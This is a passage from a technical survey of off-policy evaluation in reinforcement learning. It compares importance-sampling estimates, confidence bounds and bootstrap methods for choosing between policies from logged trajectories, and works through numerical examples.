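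An alternative divides the sum of the weights by the largest one. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) lists it among the standard variants and notes that it is more conservative. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking a closely related quantity, the largest weight's expected share of the total, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. In their demonstration, this check detected the failure that the estimated variance had missed. But they also give a case where it fails, in which nearly all the weights are one half and a single outcome, too rare to appear in the log, carries about half of the candidate's probability.

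The true effective sample size can also exceed n, which neither expression allows. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that a well-chosen behaviour policy can give a more accurate estimate than running the candidate would. For rewards of 0 or 1, the behaviour policy should take each action in proportion to the candidate's probability of taking it times the square root of the action's chance of a reward. In a simulation with 10,000 possible actions, the candidate chose among the ten best. There, 1,000 records concentrated on ten actions with high estimated rewards were as informative as 100,000 records of uniformly random actions. The number of trajectories needed therefore depends on the behaviour policy that will produce them.

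### How far apart the policies can be

Even the second moment overstates how many trajectories the IS estimate needs to become accurate, because very rare outcomes can make the variance large while almost never affecting the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that an accurate estimate takes roughly exp(L) trajectories, where L is the average logarithm of the weight under the candidate. In the two-action example, exp(L) grows as about 1.02ᵀ, compared with 1.04ᵀ for the second moment and 1.44ᵀ for the squared range. At T = 200, the three are about 56, 2,600 and 5 × 10³¹.

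However, a log of 56 trajectories would not be enough, because exp(L) is only a first approximation. Chatterjee and Diaconis left a gap between the sample sizes they proved too small and those they proved sufficient. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with an exact condition for estimating the probability of an event, such as a student passing the final test. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems with increasingly large logs, the ratio of the IS estimate to the true probability p approaches 1 if and only if w/(np) approaches 0 for trajectories that the candidate would generate and in which the event occurs. This means that any trajectory typical of the candidate's successes must contribute only a negligible share of the total.

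For an event that always occurs, p is 1 and the estimate is the average weight. At T = 200, about half the trajectories that π1 would generate have weights of 56 or more, and about one in twenty has a weight above 5,000. The log must therefore contain many times 5,000 trajectories before the average weight is reliably close to 1. As T grows, Beh and colleagues' condition requires n to exceed exp(L) by a factor whose logarithm grows faster than √T, because the logarithm of the weight varies by an amount proportional to √T.

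These results concern the accuracy of a single estimate. Choosing between two policies also requires the error to be small compared with the gap Δ, so the number of trajectories needed again includes the factor 1/Δ².

### Whether choosing is easier than estimating

Choosing a policy requires only the sign of the gap, so it might seem to need less data than estimating two values. Dereventsov, Daws and Webster (2021), in *Offline Policy Comparison under Limited Historical Agent-Environment Interactions*, argue that it does. They note that an error that shifts both estimates equally leaves their order unchanged. Their estimator, for one-step problems, multiplies each logged reward by the candidate's probability of the logged action, without dividing by the behaviour policy's probability. It can also include a baseline, which is a guess at the reward for each action. Assuming that the logged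 actions are uniformly distributed, their main theorem states that the comparison is correct with probability at least

1 − exp( −n²Δ² / (8|A|⁴R²) )

where |A| is the number of actions and R depends on the range of rewards and the baseline.

The n² in this bound cannot be right in general. Suppose one action earns 0.50005 in every situation and the other earns 0.49995, and one candidate always takes the first action while the other always takes the second. With a million records and no baseline, the theorem implies that an error is practically impossible. But the result depends mainly on which action happens to appear more often in the log, and it is wrong about 46% of the time.

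Without a baseline, and with a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly, Dereventsov and colleagues' estimate is the IS estimate divided by the number of actions, so it ranks the candidates in the same order. Any advantage must come from the baseline, and a bad baseline can reverse the ranking however large the log. If two actions earn 0.55 and 0.45 but the baseline values are 0.3 and 0.7, the estimates converge to 0.425 and 0.575, which ranks the worse action first. Dereventsov and colleagues report better rankings than other methods in several experiments, which is plausible when the baseline is accurate, but their theorem does not establish that comparison needs less data.

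In the worst case, choosing the better of two policies takes as much data as estimating a policy's value. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove this by turning any selection procedure into an estimation procedure. To estimate the value of a policy π, they add a new first step where one candidate exits with a known reward r and the other continues and follows π. If the procedure selects the exit, the value of π is probably below r, and otherwise it is probably above. Repeating the comparison with different values of r narrows the estimate, and the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision. A selection procedure that needed little data could therefore be used to estimate values with little data too.

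Known limits on estimation therefore also apply to selection. For some problems with A actions, H steps and more than 2H states, any procedure that reliably picks a policy within ε of the best needs on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/ε² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every behaviour policy, with or without importance weights. Allowing a safe rule to refuse does not avoid the limit. If the rule returned the better policy with probability 1 − η whenever the gap was at least ε, the staff could turn it into such a procedure by picking arbitrarily after each refusal.

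This limit also shows how much of the safe rule's data requirement is unavoidable. With two equally likely logged actions at each step and candidate policies that never randomise, the largest weight and the second moment are both 2ᵀ. The number of trajectories the formula requires grows as the square of the range, or 4ᵀ, while the limit grows as 2ᵀ⁻¹. A bound that depended mainly on the second moment would bring the requirement close to the best possible growth rate for the hardest problems, but that rate is still exponential in T.

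Some problems are easier. Liu and colleagues point out that if all the candidates have the same value, any choice is acceptable, even when that value is hard to estimate. Choosing can also be easier when the candidates mostly behave alike, because whatever they share does not affect the difference between their values.

Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that, when the learner can choose what data to collect, estimating only the differences between policies is enough in one-step problems but not in problems with several steps. They describe two policies that take the same first action and then differ only in two states, which they reach with probability at most 3ε. Estimating each policy's value separately to within ε would take on the order of 1/ε² trajectories. If the only difficulty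 were learning the rewards in those two states, a constant number would be enough. The true minimum is at least (1/ε) × ln(1/(2.4δ)), or about 210 trajectories for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, because the better policy also depends on how often each of the two states occurs, which depends on the first step, where the policies are identical. Narang and colleagues therefore learn how one reference policy behaves and then estimate only how the others differ from it.

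## Tighter bounds that keep the guarantee

In the two-action example at T = 50, Algorithm 2 needs about 15 billion trajectories to return the better policy from half of all logs, because its margin depends only on the range ω. Several other inequalities also use the values in the log, and the best of them needs only a few thousand trajectories. These inequalities assume nothing about the shape of the distribution and hold at every log size, so the error guarantee stays exact, whereas t-tests and bootstrap methods only approximate it.

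### Using the observed spread

The simplest replacement is the empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009 and Thomas and colleagues applied to weighted returns. Suppose that X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, lie between 0 and b, and have the same mean μ. If X̄ is their average and S² is their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

μ ≥ X̄ − √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

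The first term after X̄ depends on the observed spread and shrinks as 1/√n, like Hoeffding's margin. The range b appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n. The logarithm contains 2/δ even though the bound is one-sided, because the proof has to allow for errors in S² as well as in X̄.

The inequality also applies to the differences Dᵢ, with ω in place of b, and it bounds the error in both directions. Only one direction of error is possible for a given pair of policies, so the bound in each direction can use the whole of δ. In the two-action example at T = 10, with 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the spread contributes 0.06 to the margin and the range contributes 0.11. The total of 0.17 is below the gap of 0.2, and the rule returns π1 from over 90% of logs. With Hoeffding's margin of 0.53, it returned neither policy for almost all of them.

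The range term also protects against logs that have low sample variance only because the largest weights are missing. In the one-step example with a good-action probability of 0.01, a log of 100 trajectories that misses the good action has a sample variance of zero. Its empirical Bernstein margin is still 8.8, all from the range term, so the rule abstains.

### Capping large weighted returns

Long trajectories make even the last term too large. At T = 50, the empirical Bernstein rule still needs about 810,000 trajectories to return π1 from half of all logs. Thomas and colleagues removed the range from the bound altogether by capping the weighted returns. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, choose a cap c, and replace each weighted return X = wG with Y = min(X, c). Capping can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. Since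 Y lies between 0 and c, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives

V ≥ Ȳ − √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

where S² is now the sample variance of the capped values.

A high cap makes the last term large, and a low cap cuts away too much of the mean. The best cap c depends on the data, but it must not depend on the trajectories used to compute the bound. Otherwise the capped values would no longer be independent, and an analyst who tried many caps would tend to pick one whose bound happened to be too high. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose c using a random 1/20 of the log. From the mean and variance of that part, they predict the bound each cap would give on the remaining 19/20. They take the cap with the highest prediction and compute the actual bound from those 19/20 alone. In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside a fifth instead, reasoning that this can waste at most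 20% of the data.

Their comparison on the simplified mountain-car problem used 100,000 trajectories, whose weighted returns averaged 0.191.

| Method | What enters the bound | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | Mean and spread of the capped values, and the cap | 0.154 |
| Anderson | The sorted values | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Mean, spread and range | −129,703 |
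| Hoeffding | Mean and range | −5,831,000 |

The two negative bounds are uninformative. Hoeffding's inequality multiplies the largest possible weighted return, about 1.5 billion, by 0.0039, and the empirical Bernstein inequality multiplies it by 0.000086. With the best cap, around 100, the last term of the truncated bound is only about 0.009. The rest of the shortfall comes from the spread and from the part of the mean that the cap removes.

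Anderson's inequality does not need a largest possible value either. It limits how far the observed distribution can be from the true one at any point and takes the lowest mean that this limit allows. That mean is the average after setting the largest values, a fraction √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the total, to zero. With 100,000 trajectories, this fraction is 0.43%, or about 430 trajectories. Setting their values to zero lowered the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so they had supplied about 70% of the estimate. The inequality also requires all trajectories to come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to a log that several behaviour policies produced.

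Thomas and colleagues also tested the bounds on a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. Each trajectory had 20 steps, and the return was the number of clicks. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the proposed one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the truncated bound for the proposed policy was 0.077, just above the existing policy's value. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with many more trajectories.

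### An upper bound for the rival policy

The website comparison needed only a lower bound, because it compared a new policy with the behaviour policy, whose value an analyst can estimate without weights. To choose between two new policies, the staff need a lower bound on one and an upper bound on the other. Capping does not directly provide an upper bound. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) point out in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* that the capped mean may be below the true value, so an upper bound on the capped mean may be too. Capping the differences Dᵢ does not help either, because large weights under π2 make some of them extremely negative.

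The solution is to apply the same method to what the rival fails to earn. With returns between 0 and 1, the shortfall of a trajectory is 1 − G, which also lies between 0 and 1. Weighting it gives

E[ w(1 − G) ] = E[w] − E[wG] = 1 − V

The weighted shortfalls are never negative, so the staff can cap them and compute a lower bound L on their mean, as before. If L is at most 1 − V, then V is at most 1 − L, which is the upper bound they need. Thomas stresses that the staff must reflect the returns before weighting them. Subtracting the weighted returns from their largest possible value b would also give non-negative numbers, but nearly all of them would be close to b, so any useful cap would remove almost all of their value.

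The rule returns π1 if the lower bound for π1 is above the upper bound for π2, returns π2 if the lower bound for π2 is above the upper bound for π1, and otherwise refuses to choose. If π1 is better, the rule can return π2 only if the lower bound for π2 is above π2's true value or the upper bound for π1 is below π1's true value. If each of the four bounds fails with probability at most δ/2, the probability of an error is at most δ.

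The equation above needs the support condition because it uses E[w] = 1. Chandak and colleagues assume the condition, but the upper bound is valid without it. If the behaviour policy never takes some action that the rival takes, the weighted shortfalls omit every trajectory containing that action. Because 1 − G is never negative, the omission can only lower their mean, so L is still a lower bound on 1 − V. Thomas and colleagues give the matching argument for the lower bound on V. In effect, the missing trajectories get a return of 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper bound. As the log grows, the gap between the two bounds approaches 1 − E[w], which is the candidate's probability of producing a trajectory that the log cannot contain. Without the support condition, an upper bound computed directly from the weighted returns can be too low, so Algorithm 2 can lose its guarantee.

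The same mechanism prevents a wrong choice in the problem with the 2-step and 80-step chains, where the WIS estimates strongly favoured the worse policy. The support condition holds, but the largest weights are so rare that the observed weights average about 0.5. After scaling, the returns that carry appreciable weight are close to 0, so the weighted shortfalls also average about 0.5. Both upper bounds therefore stay at about 0.5 or higher while both lower bounds stay near 0, so the rule chooses neither policy.

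Reflection needs much more data when returns are a small fraction of their maximum. On the website, a trajectory could earn up to 20 clicks but usually earned none, so 1 − G is almost always 1 and the weighted shortfall is nearly equal to the weight. The two policies' values, divided by 20, differ by about 0.0005. To detect that difference, the upper bound would have to estimate the average weight to within 0.0005, which takes tens of millions of trajectories if the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If the staff know that returns can't exceed some number smaller than 20, they should divide by that number instead.

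### Smoothing and betting

A hard cap treats a weighted return of 101 and one of 10,000 alike if c is 100. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, reduce large values gradually. For a constant λ > 0 fixed in advance, their lower bound is

V ≥ (1/(λn)) × Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ) / (λn)

When λ = 0.01, a weighted return of 1 counts as 0.995, one of 100 counts as 69, and one of 10,000 counts as 462. The bound has no term for the range or the variance.

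It has a short proof. Each 1 + λXᵢ has expectation 1 + λV, so the product of the n ratios (1 + λXᵢ)/(1 + λV) has expectation 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. When it does not, taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

ln(1 + λV) ≥ (1/n) × Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ) / n

Since ln(1 + λV) is at most λV, the stated bound follows. Solving for V without this inequality gives a slightly higher bound, which is also in the paper.

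Sakhi and colleagues study one-step decisions and leave reinforcement learning to future work, but their proof requires only independent, non-negative terms with mean V. The weighted returns of whole trajectories meet this requirement. Reflected returns do too, so V can be bounded from both above and below. If the support condition fails, the terms' mean is below the quantity of interest, which only makes the bound more conservative.

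The main difficulty is choosing λ, because the best value depends on the distribution of the weighted returns, which the staff do not know. In the two-action example at T = 10, the rule would need only 210 trajectories to return π1 from half of all logs if λ were about 0.5. Sakhi and colleagues set λ to 1/√n in their selection experiments, and with that choice the rule needs about 1,550 trajectories.

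Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid this choice by using a betting argument. Suppose someone claims that the candidate's value is ν. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each trajectory, spends a fraction b of it on tickets that cost ν each and pay X each. After n trajectories, the gambler's wealth is

W(ν) = ∏ᵢ ( 1 − b + b × Xᵢ/ν )

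If the claim is true, the bets are fair, the expected wealth is 1, and the wealth exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the true value is higher than ν, the bets are favourable and, with a suitable b, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. The lower bound is the smallest ν at which the wealth is still no more than 1/δ. (A stronger version of Markov's inequality makes this bound hold at every log size simultaneously, which matters if the staff look at the data repeatedly.)

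Logarithmic smoothing is a special case of this method. Setting λ = b/((1 − b)ν) turns each factor of the wealth into (1 + λXᵢ)/(1 + λν), the ratio in the proof above, so fixing λ amounts to fixing the size of the bets in advance. Ryu and colleagues divide the initial money among all values of b from 0 to 1 and bet each share using its own b. The combined wealth is always at least 1/√(π(n + 1)) times the wealth from the best single b chosen in hindsight, where π is the number 3.14159…. Because wealth can grow exponentially, this loss adds only a logarithmic term to the bound. They prove that the distance between their bound and the true value shrinks roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the weighted returns over √n, up to a logarithmic factor.

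Ryu and colleagues note that an upper bound is difficult to obtain for quantities with no upper limit. Weighted returns can lack such a limit, but returns themselves have a known maximum, so the reflected version avoids the problem.

The next table shows approximately how many trajectories each rule needs to return π1 from half of all logs in the two-action example with δ = 0.05. The empirical Bernstein column uses the differences Dᵢ, and the three columns to its right use a lower bound for π1 and a reflected upper bound for π2. The numbers for the capped rule hold if the first 1/20 of the log leads to the best cap.

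| T | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Capped | Smoothing, λ = 1/√n | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,100 | 810 | 880 | 1,550 | 400 |
| 20 | 270,000 | 4,200 | 1,550 | 1,650 | 700 |
| 50 | 15 billion | 810,000 | 5,900 | 2,450 | 2,800 |

The number of trajectories required by Hoeffding's bound grows as the square of the largest weight, and the number required by the empirical Bernstein bound grows in proportion to the largest weight once T is large. The other three requirements do not depend on the largest weight. At T = 10, capping and reflection offer no improvement over the empirical Bernstein rule, because the largest weight is only 6.2. Betting needs the fewest trajectories at T = 10 and T = 20, but smoothing does slightly better at T = 50, where the default λ happens to suit the problem. No bound of this kind removes the exponential growth caused by the weights, but that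 growth is slow here because the candidates are close to the behaviour policy.

### A self-normalised bound for one-step problems

The self-normalised bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues starts from the WIS estimate instead. For any x of at least 2, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−x),

V ≥ B × (WIS − ε) − √( x/(2n) )

where ε = √( 2(S + U)(x + ½ ln(1 + S/U)) ), and a negative value of WIS − ε counts as 0. S measures how strongly the estimate could react if fresh draws replaced the weights one at a time, U is the average of S over all the actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in the recorded contexts, and B is the factor for bias. To compute B, one takes the sum of all the weights but one, choosing the one whose removal leaves the smallest sum. B is 1 divided by the expected value of n over that sum, or 1 if this is smaller.

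The bound is loose when the weights are mild because of S. Even if the candidate is identical to the behaviour policy, S and U are both 4/n. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, that makes ε about 0.25, whereas Hoeffding's margin for the same policy is 0.04.

After finding a mistake in their treatment of the bias, Kuzborskij and colleagues added a requirement to their original theorem that exactly one action per context earns a reward. Whether the original bound holds without this requirement is an open problem. The requirement also rules out reflection when there are more than two actions, because replacing each reward with 1 minus the reward would give every action but one a reward of 1. Kuzborskij and colleagues expect their approach could also produce an upper bound but do not derive one. The method works only for one-step problems, because S and U come from redrawing actions in fixed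 contexts.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

The selection experiments with these bounds tested pessimism rather than safe selection. This rule computes a lower bound on each candidate's value and returns the policy with the highest bound. It guarantees, with high probability, that the returned policy is worth at least its lower bound, but not that it is better than the other candidates.

The difference can be large, as in the one-step example when the good-action probability is only 0.001. The better policy, π1, always takes the good action, and π2, the behaviour policy, is worth about 0.10. With 1,000 trajectories, the empirical Bernstein lower bound for π2 is about 0.09. The lower bound for π1 is below that unless the good action appears at least 22 times, and on average it appears once. Pessimism therefore returns the worse policy from practically every log, although its guarantee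 holds. The safe rule refuses to choose because the reflected upper bound for π1 is 1.

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested pessimistic selection on classification tasks. The context is an example to classify, the action is a label, and only the correct label earns a reward. The behaviour policy preferred the wrong label for two of the classes. The candidates were a policy that strongly preferred the correct label and two policies trained on the log to maximise the IS and WIS estimates respectively. On artificial data with five classes, they selected the best policy in all ten trials using their bound, whether the log had 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 records. For the other methods, they report average rewards instead of counts. With 5,000 records, the policies selected using their bound earned an average reward of 1.00. The average was 0.71 using an empirical Bernstein bound on IS estimates with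 reduced weights, and 0.90 using a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance weights with a fitted model and here had no confidence bound.

On each of eight real datasets, the bound from Kuzborskij and colleagues led to an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, while the doubly robust estimate led to rewards from 0.21 to 0.91. Other confidence bounds often did about as well on the larger datasets, so the results are stronger evidence for using a confidence bound than for using this particular one. On two datasets, every bound was uninformative at δ = 0.01, so Kuzborskij and colleagues raised δ to 0.05 to get usable results. Raising δ for this reason is acceptable when comparing methods, but not when making a real decision.

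Sakhi and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 classification datasets with ten random seeds each, or 110 runs. They added noise to the rewards, so the correct label earned a reward 80% of the time and any other label 20% of the time. The four policies to choose from were the faulty behaviour policy, a nearly ideal policy and two policies trained on the log. They used 20% of each dataset for training, 50% for selection and the remaining 30% to measure the policies' true values. They counted how often each method selected the best policy, one better than the behaviour policy but not the best, or one worse than the behaviour policy.

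| Basis for selection | Best | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS estimate | 75 | 24 | 11 |
| WIS estimate | 85 | 15 | 10 |
| Self-normalised bound | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound with capped weights | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Capped bound derived by Sakhi and colleagues | 35 | 75 | 0 |
| Implicit exploration | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 86 | 24 | 0 |

Implicit exploration shrinks the weights by adding a constant to the behaviour policy's probability in the denominator. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the WIS estimate did and never chose a policy worse than the existing one. All 21 choices of a worse policy came from the two estimates without bounds, on datasets with fewer than 1,500 examples.

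None of the 110 runs chose a worse policy, but the true rate of worse choices could still be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent. The behaviour policy was one of the options. Its weights are all 1, so its lower bound is close to its true value, and a candidate with a wide margin is unlikely to beat it. The paper has no separate category for keeping the behaviour policy, so some of the choices in the "better" column presumably kept it. A choice between two new candidates that are both far from the behaviour policy would have no such safe option.

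The self-normalised bound never found the best policy here, although it always did in its designers' artificial tests. Small logs partly explain this, since half of a 336-example dataset is only 168 examples. But the bound also failed on the largest dataset, which provided about 14,000 records for selection. Because of the added noise, wrong labels sometimes earn rewards, so the bound's proof does not cover this test.

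Ryu and colleagues compared betting with smoothing and the empirical Bernstein bound on three datasets, with 48 trained policies to choose from, three log sizes and 50 random seeds. In all nine settings, betting was either the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best, but its advantage over the much older empirical Bernstein bound was small. With the smallest logs, the policies that betting selected improved on a baseline trained on the plain IS estimate by 44%, 36% and 45% on the three datasets, compared with 41%, 34% and 45% for the empirical Bernstein bound and 35%, 31% and 41% for smoothing.

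All three sets of experiments test single decisions, where each weight is one ratio of probabilities. The smoothing and betting guarantees also hold for trajectories, but the success rates do not carry over. The weight for a 50-step trajectory is a product of 50 ratios and can vary far more than any weight in these tests, so a method that found the best policy in 86 of 110 runs might choose no policy in nearly every run.

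## Approximate bounds and model-based estimates

In the two-action example at T = 50, the betting rule needs about 2,800 trajectories to return the better policy from half of all logs. If the average difference D̄ were exactly normally distributed, a t-test would need only about 270. At T = 10, the betting rule needs about 400 and the t-test about 35. However, using the t-test means giving up the exact error guarantee. It keeps the chance of returning the worse policy below δ only if its assumption about D̄ is true, and one can seldom tell from the log how false that assumption is.

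Thomas and colleagues call a method semi-safe if it would be safe except for a false but reasonable assumption. They defend such methods by noting that even exact bounds assume an unchanging environment, which may be the more serious error. This argument is fair when averages are close to normally distributed, but averages of long-tailed weighted returns can be far from normal.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

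For n weighted returns with average X̄ and sample standard deviation S, the t-test gives the lower bound

V ≥ X̄ − t × S/√n

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At δ = 0.05, t is 1.73 for 20 trajectories and about 1.65 for a large log. The largest possible weight does not appear in the formula. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values with finite variance is approximately normal. The theorem does not specify how many values are enough.

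The bootstrap drops the assumption of normality and estimates the distribution of X̄ from the log itself. Thomas and colleagues use a version called the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa:

1. Draw n weighted returns from the log at random, with replacement, and average them. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages.
2. Find the share of these averages that lie below X̄, and convert it to z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the share is one half, z₀ is 0.
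3. Leave out each weighted return in turn and average the rest. Call these averages yᵢ and their mean ȳ, and compute a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / ( 6 × (Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²)^(3/2) ), which measures skew.
4. With z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), compute z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)). The lower bound is the value below which a fraction Φ(z_L) of the sorted averages lie.

Without skew, z₀ and a are 0, so the bound is the 5th percentile of the averages. A long upper tail makes both positive. If both are 0.05, the bound moves up to about the 8th percentile.

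The bootstrap assumes that the log resembles the distribution it came from. If the log contains no large weights, none of the 2,000 resamples will either. The error rate of a bootstrap bound is therefore only approximately the allowed rate and can exceed it (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016, *Bootstrapping with Models*).

Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose upper tail they considered similar to that of weighted returns. They computed 95% lower bounds on its mean from samples of 20 to 2,000 values, with 100,000 trials, and counted how often the bound was above the true mean. Their exact bound, which caps large values, was never above it. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate was near 5% at every sample size.

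This test is mild because the gamma distribution has a skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry, of 1.4. In the two-action example, the weights have a skewness of 2.0 at T = 10 and about 18 at T = 50.

The simulation also tested only lower bounds, for which a long upper tail makes the t-test conservative. A lower bound fails when the sample average is too high, usually because the sample contains some very large values. Those values also raise S, which widens the margin and makes failure less likely. An upper bound fails when the sample lacks large values, which makes both the average and the margin too small. With 20 gamma values, a standard correction to the normal approximation gives the t-test an error rate of roughly 1.5% for a lower bound and 8.5% for an upper bound.

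Choosing between two policies requires both lower and upper bounds. In the one-step example, a t-test returns the worse policy at any δ when the log lacks the good action. The bootstrap does too, because all the resamples are then identical. In the problem with the 2-step and 80-step chains, the gap estimated from 1,000 trajectories favours the worse policy by about 12 standard errors.

Reflecting the returns before weighting them prevents both errors. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna and colleagues report a related problem, that bootstrap bounds on IS estimates were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Most weights are close to zero and pull the estimate toward zero, which is too high if returns are negative.

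Reflection does not restore the guarantee. If a candidate identical to the behaviour policy earns a return of 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, about 37% of logs of 100 trajectories contain only 1s. For those logs, both methods give a lower bound of 1, which is above the true value of 0.99.

### Testing one candidate against a threshold

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues used these bounds for an easier task than choosing between two new policies. Their procedure searches one part of the log for a promising candidate policy and tests it on the rest. It returns the candidate if the lower bound on its value reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". In the experiments, the threshold was an estimate of the initial policy's value, and δ was 0.05.

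The search looks for the policy with the highest WIS estimate among those likely to pass the test. With few trajectories, it tends to find policies that only appear good. A second version of the search therefore considers only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. For example, if the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation sets the proportions by repeatedly searching part of the search data and checking the result on the rest.

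In the mountain-car problem, the exact bound never led to a change of policy with 50 trajectories. It produced an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation. The bootstrap could produce an improvement with as few as 50, and the t-test needed a number between those of the other two methods. By 5,000 trajectories, all three methods returned an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues also tested a version that runs each accepted policy to collect more data, an option that staff with a fixed log do not have. With 200 trajectories and either approximate bound, it reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86 in mountain car, compared with about 0.6 for a single search of a fixed log. Data from better policies made it easier to evaluate even better ones.

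The procedure wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car, and never in a small grid world or a digital marketing simulation. These rates are far below the allowed 5%, but they do not show that the approximate bounds are safe elsewhere. The procedure can err only if the candidate is worse than the threshold. The search chose candidates for their high estimated value, and the initial policies left room for improvement, so few candidates may have been worse than the threshold. The marketing curves average only ten runs, and if the error count comes from the same runs, seeing no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of 26% per run. Because the threshold was fixed, the tests also never needed an upper bound on a rival policy's value, which is where long tails cause the most problems.

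### Estimates from a learned model

Both approximate bounds rely on importance weights. Another approach uses the log to estimate the rewards and the probabilities of what follows each action, then uses this model of the environment to calculate how much reward each candidate policy would earn.

A model can combine pieces of different trajectories. In the row of ten states where the far-sighted policy moves right, IS picked the worse policy around 60% of the time from 1,000 trajectories. Every action in that problem has a fixed result, so a table of the result of each action in each state is an exact model once the log contains every state-action pair. Practically every log of 1,000 trajectories contains them all, and the model then gives the correct values of the two policies, about 198 and 1,729.

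Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the large-sample variance of such an estimate. With n trajectories it is 1/n times

Σₜ E[ ( dₜ(s, a) / dₜᵇ(s, a) )² × Var( R + V(s′) | s, a ) ]

Here dₜ is the probability that the candidate is in state s and takes action a at step t, dₜᵇ is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and E is the expectation over data from the behaviour policy. V(s′) is the candidate's expected reward from the next state onward. The formula uses one ratio per step instead of a product of ratios over the whole trajectory. In the row of ten states, the variance inside the sum is zero.

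This works only if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. A tutor does not record what a student knows, so a table based on the last answer alone may be wrong no matter how large the log is.

Suppose a tutor sets two exercises, each of type A or type B, and students learn only if both have the same type. The return is 1 for two A's, 0.6 for two B's and 0 for a mixed pair, and the behaviour policy picks each type half the time. An analyst fits a model in which each exercise makes a separate contribution to learning. The best fit predicts 0.6 for two A's, 0.4 for a mixed pair and 0.2 for two B's. The model therefore ranks a policy that always sets A and then B above one that always sets two B's, although the first is worth 0 and the second 0.6.

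As the log grows, the confidence intervals around the two predictions shrink toward 0.4 and 0.2, so a selection rule based on them returns the worse policy with probability approaching 1, whatever δ is. Importance sampling estimates from the same log would converge to 0 and 0.6.

Hanna and colleagues distinguish between this kind of bias and the kind that comes from missing data. If the log lacks some action in some state, the analyst has to assume a result, and a pessimistic assumption keeps a lower bound on the safe side. Bias from the wrong type of model does not disappear with more data. They prove that the error in a candidate's estimated value is at most

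2 × L × r_max × √( 2 × E[ w × ln(p/p̂) ] )

where L is the trajectory length, r_max is the largest reward in one step, and p and p̂ are the probabilities of a trajectory under the candidate in the real environment and in the model. The weight w appears because the log comes from the behaviour policy, so the model has to be accurate where the candidate would go. Hanna and colleagues found the bound too loose to subtract from an estimate. The proof can be tightened by a factor of four, but p remains unknown.

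Hanna and colleagues tested a linear and a nonlinear model on a simulated point moving among cliffs, where the true dynamics are linear. Lower bounds based on the linear model quickly approached the true value, while those based on the nonlinear model settled on a value that was too low. A lower bound that is too low is still valid, but they warn that a wrong model can just as easily produce one that is too high.

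Even the right type of model can give intervals that are too narrow. Wang and colleagues repeatedly generate new trajectories from the fitted model and re-estimate the candidate's value to see how much it varies. These trajectories cannot include events that were absent from the log used to fit the model. They prove that the resulting intervals have the right coverage as the log grows without limit. In a grid with a cliff, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 72% of 100 trials with 50 trajectories, 86% with 100, and 95% with 500. Resampling whole trajectories instead gave 93%, 99% and 93%. On average, its intervals were wider than the model-based ones with 50 trajectories but narrower with 100.

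Intervals can also be biased when the estimate doesn't come from a model of the environment. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* found that, in one-step problems, bootstrap intervals missed the true value more often where the underlying estimate was less accurate.

 The explanation given in that 2026 paper is that the intervals inherit the bias of the estimate at their centre.

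### Doubly robust estimates

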